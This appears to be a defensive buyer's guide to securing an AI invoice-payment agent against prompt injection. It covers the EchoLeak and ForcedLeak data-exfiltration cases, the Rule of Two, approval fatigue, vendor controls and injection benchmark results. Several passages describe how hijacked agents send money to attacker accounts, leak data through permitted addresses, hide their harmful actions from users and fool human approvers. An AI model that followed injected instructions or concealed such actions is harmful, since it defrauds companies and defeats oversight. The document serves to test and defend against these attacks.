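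In both cases a trusted destination led to an untrusted recipient. A list of destinations therefore needs an owner to check why each entry is there, who controls it, whether outsiders can publish there and whether it forwards requests elsewhere. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* uses Google Docs as an example of an address to trust, although anyone with a Google account can create documents there. Specific addresses are safer than whole domains for this reason.

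The Frontier Model Forum describes another defence, in which software automatically fetches only addresses that are already in a public index. An address containing freshly stolen data would almost certainly not be in the index, so the software would not fetch it automatically. The invoice agent can use a simpler rule and load no remote images or links.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

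EchoLeak and ForcedLeak both depended on access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, a combination Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison (2025) wrote that researchers had already found attacks of this type in a dozen products.

Removing any one of the three should prevent the theft. The Frontier Model Forum applies this to an assistant that reads email from strangers, searches the user's inbox and sends messages. Its developer could limit incoming mail to trusted senders, restrict which messages the assistant can search, or allow outgoing mail only to approved recipients.

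Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent may have at most two of three properties in any session that doesn't require human approval. Fogel, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, takes the three properties from the trifecta. The SC Media column lists them more broadly as processing untrusted inputs, accessing sensitive systems and changing state externally. The broader list covers an invoice agent's payment to a false account, because the payment changes something outside the agent. A buyer who looks only for data leaks could overlook that payment, since it doesn't send private data to anyone.

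The invoice agent has all three properties under either version. The company could satisfy the rule by requiring a person to approve the payment or by splitting the agent into two models, as in the dual-model pattern.

Fogel says both ideas help reduce the damage an attack can do, but that researchers have shown attacks can work with only two of the properties. The article doesn't identify that research. Suppose an agent reads public complaints and can cancel orders, but has no access to private data. A hostile complaint could make it cancel other customers' orders. The invoice email that Barracuda described needed only an assistant that reads and summarizes mail, because an employee would send the money.

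The properties also don't account for amounts. An agent that can pay £50 and one that can pay £5 million can both change external state, so they get the same score. The Rule of Two is useful for finding agents that urgently need redesigning or supervision, but passing it doesn't make an agent safe.

Following the rule can also make an agent less useful. The Sophos author argues that the most useful agents tend to read private data, take in outside information and act on both, and that pilot projects have failed because their agents were too restricted. That objection is fair for a general assistant, but the invoice agent does one repetitive job, and most of these restrictions remove abilities it would never use.

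### When human approval fails

The Rule of Two relies heavily on human approval, which is less effective when people pay little attention. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users ignore approval requests or click through them, which creates an "illusion of oversight". This approval fatigue gets worse as routine requests increase.

Suppose the agent prepares 200 payments a day. A clerk who spends 30 seconds on each needs 100 minutes, which is too long to stay alert, and 30 seconds isn't enough to investigate a payment. If software confirms that 190 of them match the register and the order, the clerk can release those together after checking the total and spend five minutes on each of the remaining 10. Those 10 take 50 minutes, so the clerk gives each unusual payment ten times as much attention in about half the total time. These figures are illustrative, and a buyer can replace them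 with its own.

The agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent itself, should decide which actions need approval. Otherwise an injection can make the model treat a payment as already approved. The agencies also recommend classifying actions by their likely impact and whether they can be reversed. The gym assistant's cancellation should have needed approval on both grounds. The clerk should decide just before a payment is released, because until then it is easy to cancel and afterwards it may be impossible to recover.

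Approval can also fail when the agent writes the explanation that the approver reads. After a successful injection, the attacker can influence that explanation, so the approver might read "Regular supplier, bank details verified by accounts". EchoLeak showed that an injection can also remove the hostile email from the list of sources, so a list with no suspicious sources is not evidence that the request is safe.

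Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the tool call and the company's own records. For a payment, the screen should show the exact account number, the registered account and the amount left on the order, along with where each value came from. Any explanation from the model should appear separately, labelled as the agent's text. The approval must apply to that exact call, so any later change to the account or amount cancels it.

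Approvers should also be given questions they can answer. A clerk can't tell by looking at an eight-digit account number whether it belongs to the supplier, but software can instantly check it against the register. The clerk may know, however, that the goods arrived damaged or that the supplier has never sent such a large invoice. For bigger payments, the approver should be someone other than the person who gave the agent the task.

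### Logs, including the calls that software refused

In the procurement scenario, the log recorded which agent had acted but did not show that an attacker was directing it. A useful entry for the invoice agent would also include the clerk who started the job, each argument of the call with its provenance label, the rule that allowed or refused the call, and any human approval. An investigator could then trace an account number back to the email it came from.

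Refused calls deserve particular attention because they can reveal an attack that hasn't yet worked. One attempt to pay an unknown account might be a model error, but twenty attempts following messages from the same supplier suggest an attack or a faulty setting, and both need investigating. The agencies advise organisations to prioritise cases where guardrails trigger or people deny an action.

They also suggest restricting an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, after three refused payments from one invoice, the platform could suspend that job and alert an administrator. Suspending the whole agent would be riskier, because an attacker could then halt the company's payments by sending a few hostile invoices.

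The agent must not be able to alter these records. The agencies recommend running agents in isolated environments without write access to logs, and holding any log-deletion request until a person has reviewed it. They acknowledge that logging is difficult because agents produce large amounts of repetitive data and tools may do things the platform's monitoring doesn't cover. The company should therefore compare the platform's log with the payment system's record. A payment that appears only in the payment system's record was made through a route the platform doesn't monitor.

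### The invoice agent's permissions

The company can now replace its one-sentence purpose with a table that an engineer can implement. The amounts are examples.

| Action | What software checks at each call | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the shared mailbox | Authenticated message from a registered supplier | Handle all other messages |
| Look up orders and suppliers | Read-only access, one record at a time | Nothing |
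| Look up payment terms in contracts | Separate job that can't draft replies; result goes only to the clerk's screen | Read the terms |
| Draft a reply | Recipient from the supplier register; no attachments, links or images | Clerk reads and sends it |
| Prepare a payment for an order up to £10,000 | All conditions in the payment rule | Clerk releases it |
| Prepare a payment for a larger order | No permission | One employee prepares it and another releases it |
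| Change the supplier register | No permission | Named finance staff, after a telephone call to the supplier |
| Send files, browse the web or load remote images | No permission | No override available to the clerk |
| Change its own tools, limits or logs | No permission | Administrator, with a second person's agreement |

A successful injection could still do some harm within these limits. It could put misleading statements in a draft reply, or make the agent prepare a payment to a genuine supplier before the goods arrive. In the worst case, the agent would queue £100,000 of such payments in a day, all to accounts already in the register, and the clerk would still have to release them. The company can decide whether to accept that risk, which it couldn't do if the limits existed only in a prompt.

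### Evidence to request

The buyer should ask for a list of every tool the agent can call, with the limits on each argument and the credential each tool uses. It should compare this list with the rights recorded for the agent's account in the mailbox, database and payment system. A platform may give the agent only a lookup tool but connect it to the database through an account that can also make changes. If someone later adds a broader tool, an attacker could use those extra rights.

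The following test shows whether the scope depends on the prompt. On a test system, the vendor removes the scope wording from the system prompt and replaces the model with a script that requests forbidden actions. These could include a payment to an unknown account, a second payment for the same order, a payment of £10,001 and a file sent outside the company. Software should refuse all of them. Next, an administrator withdraws the agent's payment rights during a job. The log should show that software refused the next payment call, without waiting for the agent to restart or its credential to expire.

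The vendor should list every permitted outbound address and state who controls it, when its domain registration expires and whether it forwards requests. The list must cover addresses the chat window contacts to load images and link previews, as well as those the agent's tools use. To test this, the buyer can set up a web server that isn't on the list and have the script return a reply that includes an image from that server. If the server receives a request when the reply appears, data can leave by the same route.

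The vendor should also show the approval screen for a payment and mark which parts the model wrote. After a clerk approves the payment, the tester changes one digit of the account number before the call runs. Software should then refuse the call.

Finally, the buyer should request a sample of the log that includes refused calls. If the sample contains no refusals, either the agent never exceeded its limits or the platform doesn't record them. The tester can find out which by checking the log for the scripted calls, each of which should have an entry naming the rule that blocked it. The tester should then try to delete one of those entries using the agent's credentials.

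## What vendors document about these controls

A buyer can answer many questions from manuals and security notices before anyone sets up a test system. Some of these documents also describe defaults that a salesperson might not mention. The table below compares four products of different kinds. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building agents with little programming. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is infrastructure for agents that a customer's own engineers build. Agentforce is the Salesforce platform involved in ForcedLeak, and ChatGPT Agent is a finished assistant from OpenAI that can use websites for its user.

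Some of the differences follow from the kind of product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 agents and found that consumer products typically have built-in safeguards, while platforms for building agents generally offer optional ones. A company would normally build an invoice agent on such a platform, so its administrators would have to switch on most of the protection.

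Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information about a feature, and "none" where they confirmed that a product lacks it. The table uses "not found" and "absent" in the same way. Its first two columns are based on the vendors' manuals and announcements. The Agentforce column is based on Salesforce's security notices and press reports about them, and the ChatGPT Agent column on what the Index recorded at the end of 2025. In those two columns, "not found" is only a reason to ask the vendor about the feature.

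| Question | Copilot Studio | AgentCore | Agentforce | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can an administrator restrict sources and domains? | Yes, by kind of source or by address | Yes, for web search and for a custom browser; binding rules absent from the default browser | Not found | Not found |
| Does software scan tool results for injections? | Built-in protection against injections in outside content; exact coverage not found | Optional, since June 2026 | Not found | Not found |
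| Does something outside the model check each call? | Optional outside service; absent for "classic" agents | Yes, for calls through its gateway, once the customer attaches rules | Not found | Not found |
| Can the customer restrict outbound destinations? | Yes, for web requests | Yes, with a separate firewall service | Yes, Trusted URLs | Network access is limited; customer control not found |
| Which actions need approval? | Not found | Whichever the customer's rules specify | Several standard actions, including password resets | Sensitive ones, such as checkout |
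| What does it log? | Alerts for blocked actions, if a connector is on | Every policy decision | Not found | Not found |
| What is on by default? | Injection protection and user sign-in | Refusal of any call no rule permits, once rules are attached and enforced | Trusted URLs and the standard confirmations | Approval for sensitive actions |
| What must the buyer configure or pay for? | Data policies and the outside check | Rules, scanning (charged by use) and the firewall | The list of domains; confirmation for custom actions | Not found |
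| What risk does the vendor say remains? | Built-in protection may not be enough for some customers | Preventing prompt injection is the customer's job | An injection may succeed | Not found |

### Limits on what the agent reads

In Copilot Studio, an administrator's data policies apply to everyone in the organisation who builds agents. Microsoft lists policies that block an entire type of source, such as uploaded documents, and narrower ones that allow or deny individual public websites, SharePoint sites or addresses for web requests. It has enforced these policies for all customers since early 2025 and no longer lets anyone exempt an agent. But the administrator has to write them. For example, Copilot Studio requires sign-in by default, but unless a policy prevents it, a builder can turn this off and let anyone with the link chat with the agent.

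The policies are less help with an invoice mailbox. Microsoft lists address filtering for websites, SharePoint and web requests, but not for email senders, so the company would need another control to admit only registered suppliers. A policy can also put connectors into separate groups that can't share data, which could keep a social network away from company records. But the invoice agent's mailbox and payment connectors need to share data, so both would have to be in the same group.

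A more useful setting lets an administrator forbid event triggers, which start an agent without a person's request. If a clerk has to start each batch of invoices, an attacker who sends an email can no longer choose when the agent reads it.

AgentCore has two ways to restrict a web search, and they look alike in a demonstration. AWS's *Web Search in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds domain and published date filtering* (2026) announced in August that an agent can include a list of permitted or excluded domains in each search call. The same update lets an administrator set an allow-list at the gateway, with up to 100 domains per list. The agent's list helps it find relevant pages, but only the administrator's list is a boundary, because a model that has followed an injected instruction can leave out its own list or add the attacker's site to it.

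The browser that AgentCore supplies to agents has a similar pair of settings. Since 25 March 2026, it has accepted the rules that companies use to manage Chrome, including limits on which addresses it may visit, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore adds support for Chrome policies and custom root CA* (2026). "Managed" rules can't be overridden, but the customer must create a custom browser to use them. The default browser accepts only "recommended" rules, which managed rules override and which must be reapplied for every session.

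AWS's *Using browser enterprise policies* states that the service reads the file of rules when someone creates the browser or starts the session, and that later edits to the file don't affect that browser or session. An administrator who deletes a domain from the file may therefore wrongly believe that agents can no longer open the site.

### A check on each tool call

AgentCore comes closest to supporting the payment rule the invoice agent needs. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, where a policy engine checks each one against the customer's rules before the tool runs. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes rules that depend on who the user is and on the arguments of the call, so a rule could refuse a payment of £10,001. AWS says that once a customer attaches a policy, the gateway blocks everything that no rule permits.

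AWS also says that this applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. If an engineer gives the agent's code a direct connection to the purchasing database, the policy engine never checks that connection. The policies would look the same, so a buyer has to ask to see the agent's network connections as well.

Some rules can take account of earlier events, but only those in the same session. A company could require an approval before a transfer, stop an action after a set number of uses or keep a running total within a budget. If the invoice agent starts a new session for each invoice, a budget of £100,000 resets each time and doesn't work as a daily limit, so the payment system should keep the daily total.

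Customers can write a rule in plain English, and the service drafts a formal version in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. The service checks the draft against the tool's inputs and looks for rules that are too permissive, too strict or impossible to satisfy. Those checks should catch a rule that allows every payment, but they can't detect a draft that uses the account printed on the invoice when "the supplier's account" meant the one in the register. Someone who understands the payments should therefore read the formal version too.

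The gateway can also apply the user's own rights. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents’ data access, even when manipulated* reports an example of an agent that works for a sales employee and can retrieve the sales department's records but not finance data. This limits the records an injection could reach, but it does not limit the payments the accounts clerk is already allowed to prepare.

Copilot Studio checks each tool call through an outside service that the customer connects. Before using a tool, the agent sends the service the proposed call, the recent conversation, the results of earlier tool calls and its stated reasons for choosing the tool. The service returns "allow" or "block". Microsoft (2026) describes using its security product Defender as this service, but customers can also connect another company's service or build their own.

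Building such a service may be worth the effort. It receives the proposed values, so a company could have it compare every account number with the supplier register, which would be a deterministic control. A service that uses a language model to judge whether the call looks suspicious is another filter, and the attacker may have influenced the text given to that model, including the agent's reasons.

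Microsoft says that, by default, the agent goes ahead with the tool call if the service doesn't return a decision within one second. An administrator can choose to block the call instead when the service fails or times out, and this setting is essential for payments.

The outside check also skips agents built in the older "classic" way. If the customer hasn't connected Microsoft 365 to Defender, Defender still blocks calls, but Microsoft warns that the alerts won't appear in the Defender portal, so the security team could miss a series of attempted attacks. The outside service may also process company data in another country. Microsoft's manual labels the feature a preview that isn't meant for production use, but a Microsoft notice reposted on the website itelio gives 10 December 2025 as its general release date. A buyer should get the current status in writing.

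### Rules marked "active" that block nothing

AWS lets customers try out a rule on real traffic before enforcing it. In log-only mode, the policy engine records what the rule would have done and lets the call proceed. This is a sensible way to avoid blocking legitimate work, but a company that leaves all its rules in this mode gets no protection from them.

The settings are easy to misread because each rule has a mode, and so does the link between the policy engine and the gateway. According to AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, the link's mode takes precedence, so a rule set to "active" blocks nothing while the link is in log-only mode. The list of rules also has a "status" field, and in AWS's sample output a log-only rule has the status "ACTIVE". A screenshot showing that status is therefore not evidence that the platform blocks anything.

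The default depends on how an engineer sets up the system. AWS documents enforcement as the default for an engine attached through its ordinary programming interface, but log-only as the default in an experimental library for deploying the same thing from code. Two engineers could follow the official documentation, accept every default, and end up with one gateway that refuses forbidden payments and another that only logs them.

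In log-only mode, AWS counts the requests on which a rule would have changed the decision. It recommends running an injection filter this way for days or weeks of normal traffic before choosing a threshold. If a buyer runs the filter on emails it knows are harmless, this count is the number of false alarms. The filter doesn't block attacks in this mode, so the buyer needs other protection in the meantime.

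### Scanning that depends on region

In June 2026, AWS added optional scanning of each tool's inputs and outputs to its AgentCore gateway, covering prompt injection, harmful content and sensitive data (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). AWS describes its policy enforcement as deterministic, which is accurate for comparing a score with a threshold. But the score comes from a classifier, which has the same weaknesses as any other filter.

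The scanning feature launched in five AWS regions, the groups of data centres in which customers choose to run their systems. Policy rules had launched in 13 regions three months earlier, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). At that point, a company that kept its data in Frankfurt could use the rules but not the scanning. The August update to web search covered three regions, and only Northern Virginia and Tokyo appear in all three announcements. AWS may have added regions since. A vendor that says it offers a feature should also name the region, and the price too, because AWS charges for policy evaluations by use.

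Microsoft calls agents built in Copilot Studio "secure by default" and says they block injections from both users and outside content, with no set-up. Having the protection on by default avoids the risk that nobody enables it. But Microsoft gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or list of scanned inputs alongside the claim, so a buyer can't tell whether the protection covers, for example, the last page of a long attachment.

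### Destinations and approvals

Salesforce enforces its list of permitted destinations for every Agentforce customer, so forgetting to add a domain blocks a legitimate task but doesn't open a route for stolen data. AgentCore customers can get a similar restriction from AWS Network Firewall, which they have to set up separately. AWS describes domain filtering as a first layer of defence that needs others. A domain filter can't allow one page of a site and block another, and researchers demonstrating EchoLeak got data out through a permitted Microsoft address.

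The vendors' approval defaults depend partly on how much each vendor knows about the customer's tools. Salesforce can require confirmation for its standard actions because it designed them. OpenAI can recognise a checkout page, and ChatGPT Agent asks its user before completing the checkout. AWS cannot know which of a customer's tools move money, so its customers must write that rule themselves. Agentforce customers must do the same for custom actions, which would probably include preparing a supplier payment.

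### The risk that vendors say remains

Salesforce is fairly frank about the limits of its URL list. Its notice, quoted by The Hacker News, describes the list as a control against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection", which means Salesforce expects some injections to work. Microsoft's statements vary between pages. Its manual says that Copilot Studio agents block injection attacks, while a post promoting the outside check says that "built-in protections may not be enough" for organisations with advanced security needs. The post encourages customers to add another layer, possibly Microsoft's own, but its statement is still the safer one to plan around.

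AWS says customers who build applications on Bedrock, its model service, are responsible for preventing prompt injection, just as customers who use its databases are responsible for preventing SQL injection. This division of responsibility is reasonable up to a point, since AWS can't see what a customer's agent is for. The comparison with SQL injection is less fair, because models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. Customers can limit the damage from prompt injection, and AgentCore's gateway is one of the better tools for this, but they have to buy and configure it.

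The same division affects AWS's audit reports. AWS says that outside auditors regularly test the security of its infrastructure, and that responsibility for what customers build on it depends on the service they use. An audit of the data centre and its software does not cover a payment rule that the customer's integrator wrote. AWS advises customers on their part in its guidance on agents, where it calls filters for prompt attacks "an essential requirement" and recommends separate tests for attacks spread over several messages, false information planted in the context and injections passed from one agent to another.

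### A claim about the model and a claim about the platform

HubSpot, which sells marketing and sales software, offers an agent-building tool called Breeze. It runs only on OpenAI's models and chooses between them automatically. A salesperson might say that the model behind Breeze resists nearly all injections in OpenAI's tests. That may well be true, and it describes how the model behaved in OpenAI's test set-up, with OpenAI's tools and labels.

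HubSpot's software and the customer both affect whether an agent built in Breeze will act on a hostile message without asking anyone. Staufer and colleagues found that Breeze requires approval for actions by default, that the person building an agent can change this, and that agents started automatically can run in the background without approval. Testing the OpenAI model could not reveal any of this, or how the platform labels an email before passing it to the model.

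HubSpot had an outside firm, PacketLabs, run a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results, so an outsider can't tell whether the testers tried prompt injection.

A buyer could make the same mistake with two products from one company. OpenAI published a system card for ChatGPT Agent. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes such cards as formal documents covering an agent's autonomy, behaviour and risks. Staufer and colleagues found that AgentKit, OpenAI's tool for building agents, has optional safeguards, but they found little information about built-in ones. A customer who builds an invoice agent with AgentKit can't assume that the agent will ask for approval whenever ChatGPT Agent would.

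### How many agents come with published safety tests

The Index is the broadest available count of what agent developers disclose. Its latest edition, published in February 2026, describes 30 products as they stood on 31 December 2025.

| What developers had published | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Any internal safety results | 5 |
| Documented testing by an outside party | 3 |
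| A programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |

The four agents with their own cards were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A case study in the same paper counts only two, so the number depends on what qualifies. The three with documented outside testing were Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23 others. That leaves four agents in neither group, some of which may have had a test like HubSpot's, with a named tester but no results.

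The gap is more worrying for highly autonomous agents. The AI Agent Index website classes 13 of the agents as having frontier levels of autonomy, and only four of those have any disclosed safety evaluation of the agent. Disclosure was worst for enterprise agents, the kind a company would use for invoices. Two-thirds of the safety information that Staufer and colleagues looked for was missing for these agents, compared with 44% for chat assistants.

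To produce these figures, the team screened 95 candidates for autonomy, importance and public availability. Seven experts then filled in 45 fields for each chosen product, using manuals, websites, published papers and demonstrations, and a second person checked every entry. The team gave the companies four weeks to correct the results. Only 23% had replied in any form by publication, and four companies had sent substantive comments.

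The Index team did not test the agents. The Index records only whether developers have disclosed information, not how good that information is, so a developer with excellent private tests gets the same entry as one with none. Claude Code was the only one of the 30 products with information in all eight safety fields, but that does not necessarily make it the hardest to hijack.

The Index leaves out agents built for a single trade, such as legal work, and development frameworks that need engineering skill. It also doesn't cover AgentCore. The team read documents only in English and Mandarin. The figures are nine months old, and AWS alone has since added policy rules, scanning and domain lists, so a buyer should treat an entry as a reason to ask the vendor questions, not as a description of the product's current state.

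The two editions can't show whether disclosure is improving, because the second used different criteria and fields and dropped many academic projects. The first, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), covered 67 systems and also found very little information about safety evaluations.

### What vendors keep back

A vendor can have a good security reason for withholding detail. Published thresholds, filter wording and successful attacks would help attackers, and Nasr and colleagues did use the filters' scores to improve their attacks. Staufer and colleagues noted that documenting weaknesses could lead malicious people to vulnerable products, but they published because everything they reported was already public. A vendor may also have promised confidentiality to the firm that tested its product or to customers in whose systems a fault appeared.

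The argument is strongest for defences that rely on a model's judgement, though an attacker may be able to practise attacks on the same product. It is weak for deterministic controls. For example, knowing that payments can go only to registered accounts doesn't help an attacker pay an unregistered one.

Security isn't a good reason to leave ordinary settings undocumented either. Microsoft discloses that Copilot Studio lets a tool call through after one second without an answer, and AWS documents how to switch off its own enforcement. Both facts might interest an attacker, but a customer who doesn't know them can't fix the setting. If a competitor calls its defaults confidential, the buyer has to configure a payment agent without knowing them. Most of the companies in the Index never replied, so they didn't offer even that explanation.

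Without signing anything, a buyer can reasonably expect to learn which controls exist, which are on, who can change them, what happens when one fails, which inputs the filter doesn't scan, and which regions and licences include each feature. All of these details affect how the customer sets up the agent, and an attacker can discover many of them by using the agent.

Under a confidentiality agreement, a vendor can also share the full report of an outside test, including the version tested, the attacks, the number of attempts and the failures. It can provide the filter's error rates at the threshold the customer will use, a diagram of how data moves through the product, and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. It has good grounds to withhold only working attacks against a fault that isn't yet fixed, and it can still say which control failed and what the customer should switch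 off until the fix is ready.

The agreement has to let everyone who needs the material read it. If only the purchasing department sees a test report, the integrator who sets the agent's permissions can't use it. If the vendor won't release a copy, its engineers can go through the report with the buyer's security staff on a call. A one-page letter stating that an independent firm tested the product and was satisfied is no substitute, because it leaves out what the firm tried.

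## What published tests measure and how to read them

Published tests usually report the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate depends on which attacks are counted. Three sets of attacks from the same testing company, Gray Swan, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 single-attempt rates of 0.5%, 2.5% and 4.7%. The 0.5% rate covers every attempt in a public competition, including the poor ones. The 2.5% rate covers only attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The 4.7% rate, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, covers attacks described as "very strong". All three rates could be correct, and a salesperson could quote any of them, so a buyer needs to know which attacks a quoted rate covers.

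### The parts of an injection test

Every injection test gives an agent a legitimate task, places hostile text somewhere the agent will read it, and checks whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. The test designer's choices affect the result, as this table shows for the invoice agent.

| Part | In a test of the invoice agent | A choice that lowers the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate task | Process today's invoices | A task that doesn't involve payments |
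| Injection point | The foot of a PDF attachment | A page the agent often doesn't open |
| Attacker's goal | A payment to an unregistered account | A goal that takes five steps, all of which must work |
| Attacker's knowledge | Which tools the agent has | Nothing about the agent or its defences |
| Number of tries | 50 versions of the invoice | One version |
| Judge | Software that checks the payment queue | Counting only attacks that the clerk wouldn't notice |

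The judge is whatever decides whether an attack succeeded. If the attacker's goal is a payment, ordinary software can reliably check whether the agent made it. If the goal is a misleading summary, a person or another language model has to judge the text, and may get it wrong.

A test should also report benign task success, the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes with its defences on, because an agent that refuses to process any invoice has an attack success rate of zero.

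### AgentDojo and an early warning from NIST

Many of the results for CaMeL and FIDES come from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks created by researchers at ETH Zurich. Each of its four settings has its own tools, and each scenario pairs a user's task with an injected one. For example, the user asks for a summary of a file that contains an instruction to send money elsewhere. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the injected task.

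Anyone can download AgentDojo and run the same scenarios, which makes results easier to compare but also lets model developers prepare for its standard attacks. In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, examined this problem in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released three months earlier, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks.

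The strongest standard attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to design new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and measured them on tasks they had held back, so they could not simply fit the attacks to the test questions. The strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which the team had not designed them for. The 11% rate therefore reflected the model's learned resistance to familiar attacks and was a poor guide to how it would respond to new ones.

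CAISI also examined the results for individual tasks. Five injected tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, had an average success rate of 57%, but some succeeded far more often than others. Downloading and running a malicious program had a high success rate and could enable many further attacks, yet the average gives it the same weight as the harmless email. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

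The model is now obsolete, so these percentages don't apply to current products. The methods still matter, and later tests have used many more attackers. In a 2025 competition, participants submitted 1.8 million attacks on 22 agents in 44 scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60,000 of them succeeded, or about 3%. Yet nearly all the agents broke their rules on most of the forbidden behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts.

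### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

A later and smaller competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, tested only indirect injection. Gray Swan ran it with help from CAISI, the UK institute and several model developers. Over three weeks, 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes. They made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The 41 scenarios covered agents that write code, agents that operate a computer through its screen, and agents that use tools, such as email assistants and shopping bots.

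Every model failed at least some of the time. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that the share of attack attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scored scenarios, and on Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, in 13, or about a third. A buyer who saw only the success rate per attempt would not know in how many scenarios an attack had worked.

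**Concealment.** An attack counted as a success only if it made the agent take the harmful action and hide it from the user in its final reply. Software checked the action, and a language model then judged the reply against criteria for that scenario, such as whether it gave the user any clue about the action.

This requirement makes the published rates lower than the rates of harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the second check, which gives its published rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 has a published rate of 0.5%, and only about 24% of its harmful actions passed the second check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts.

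For the invoice agent, the higher figure is the relevant measure of how often a hijacked model would request a bad payment. The lower figure is closer to how often the clerk would see nothing wrong in the agent's reply. Both matter, but few test reports separate them.

**Transfer.** Gray Swan then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5, compared with just over half on the two most vulnerable models. These rates can't be compared with the competition's own, because this set left out every failed attempt.

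Attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, though the set had only 44 of these attacks, so the percentages are uncertain. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model, worked on Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes the same asymmetry. A vendor can therefore get a flatteringly low attack success rate by testing a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones. An attacker can develop attacks on the strongest model available and then use them on weaker ones.

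One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with a fake control panel, worked with small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which is a reason not to count the 8,648 successes as separate weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) makes the same point about large collections of attacks and reports that training on more of them left agents easier to hijack. A vendor that advertises "a million attacks tested" should say how many remained after it removed near-copies.

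**Limits.** Attackers in the Arena could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. In this respect their task was easier than that of a stranger who attacks by emailing an invoice and can't see the agent's instructions or tools. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off separate filters, so the results describe models, not complete products.

In other respects the Arena was easier on the models. Participants could not build up an attack over several messages, and the organisers normally scored each attack only once. When they re-ran successful attacks on the same model, many failed the second time, so some of the attacks that failed would presumably have succeeded on another run.

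Most models also ran without extended reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before answering. It isn't clear which way this affects the results. Reasoning made one model, Kimi K2, somewhat more resistant in the transfer tests, but Anthropic has since found that it helped Claude Opus 4.8 in coding and hurt it in web browsing.

The organisers have commercial interests. Gray Swan sells testing and monitoring, and Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed the competition and made suggestions on its design. The two government institutes commented on the scoring, which makes the results more credible than a vendor's own test.

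### Later rounds and the 2026 system cards

Gray Swan planned to update the Arena every quarter. A newer edition, dated the first quarter of 2026, appears in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July. This edition has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they worked on several models. This time, all the models used extended reasoning.

Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. For Opus 5, it was 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 3.1% and 20.0%. Among models from companies other than Anthropic, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate within 15 attempts, at 16.5%.

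Anthropic has stopped reporting the benchmark built from the 2025 competition because its models scored close to the maximum. It also tested Opus 5 against attackers that refine their attempts. These results are for the model with extended reasoning.

| Setting | Tries per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | With extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
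| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

The first two rows have almost the same attack success rate per attempt, but attackers broke a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the 14 computer scenarios. The roughly 15 successful computer attacks were all in that scenario.

The coding attacker had practised on earlier models but not on Opus 5, so its results are weaker evidence about what an attacker who studies Opus 5 could do. In the browser test, the company chose environments where the agent would always see the attack, which is a good choice because an attack the agent never reads doesn't test the model's resistance.

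The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero in the last row, which applies to Anthropic's Claude Cowork product with "auto mode" on. Auto mode scans incoming tool results and blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Without those safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded. A company that buys another vendor's platform running the same model may not get auto mode, so it can't assume the same result.

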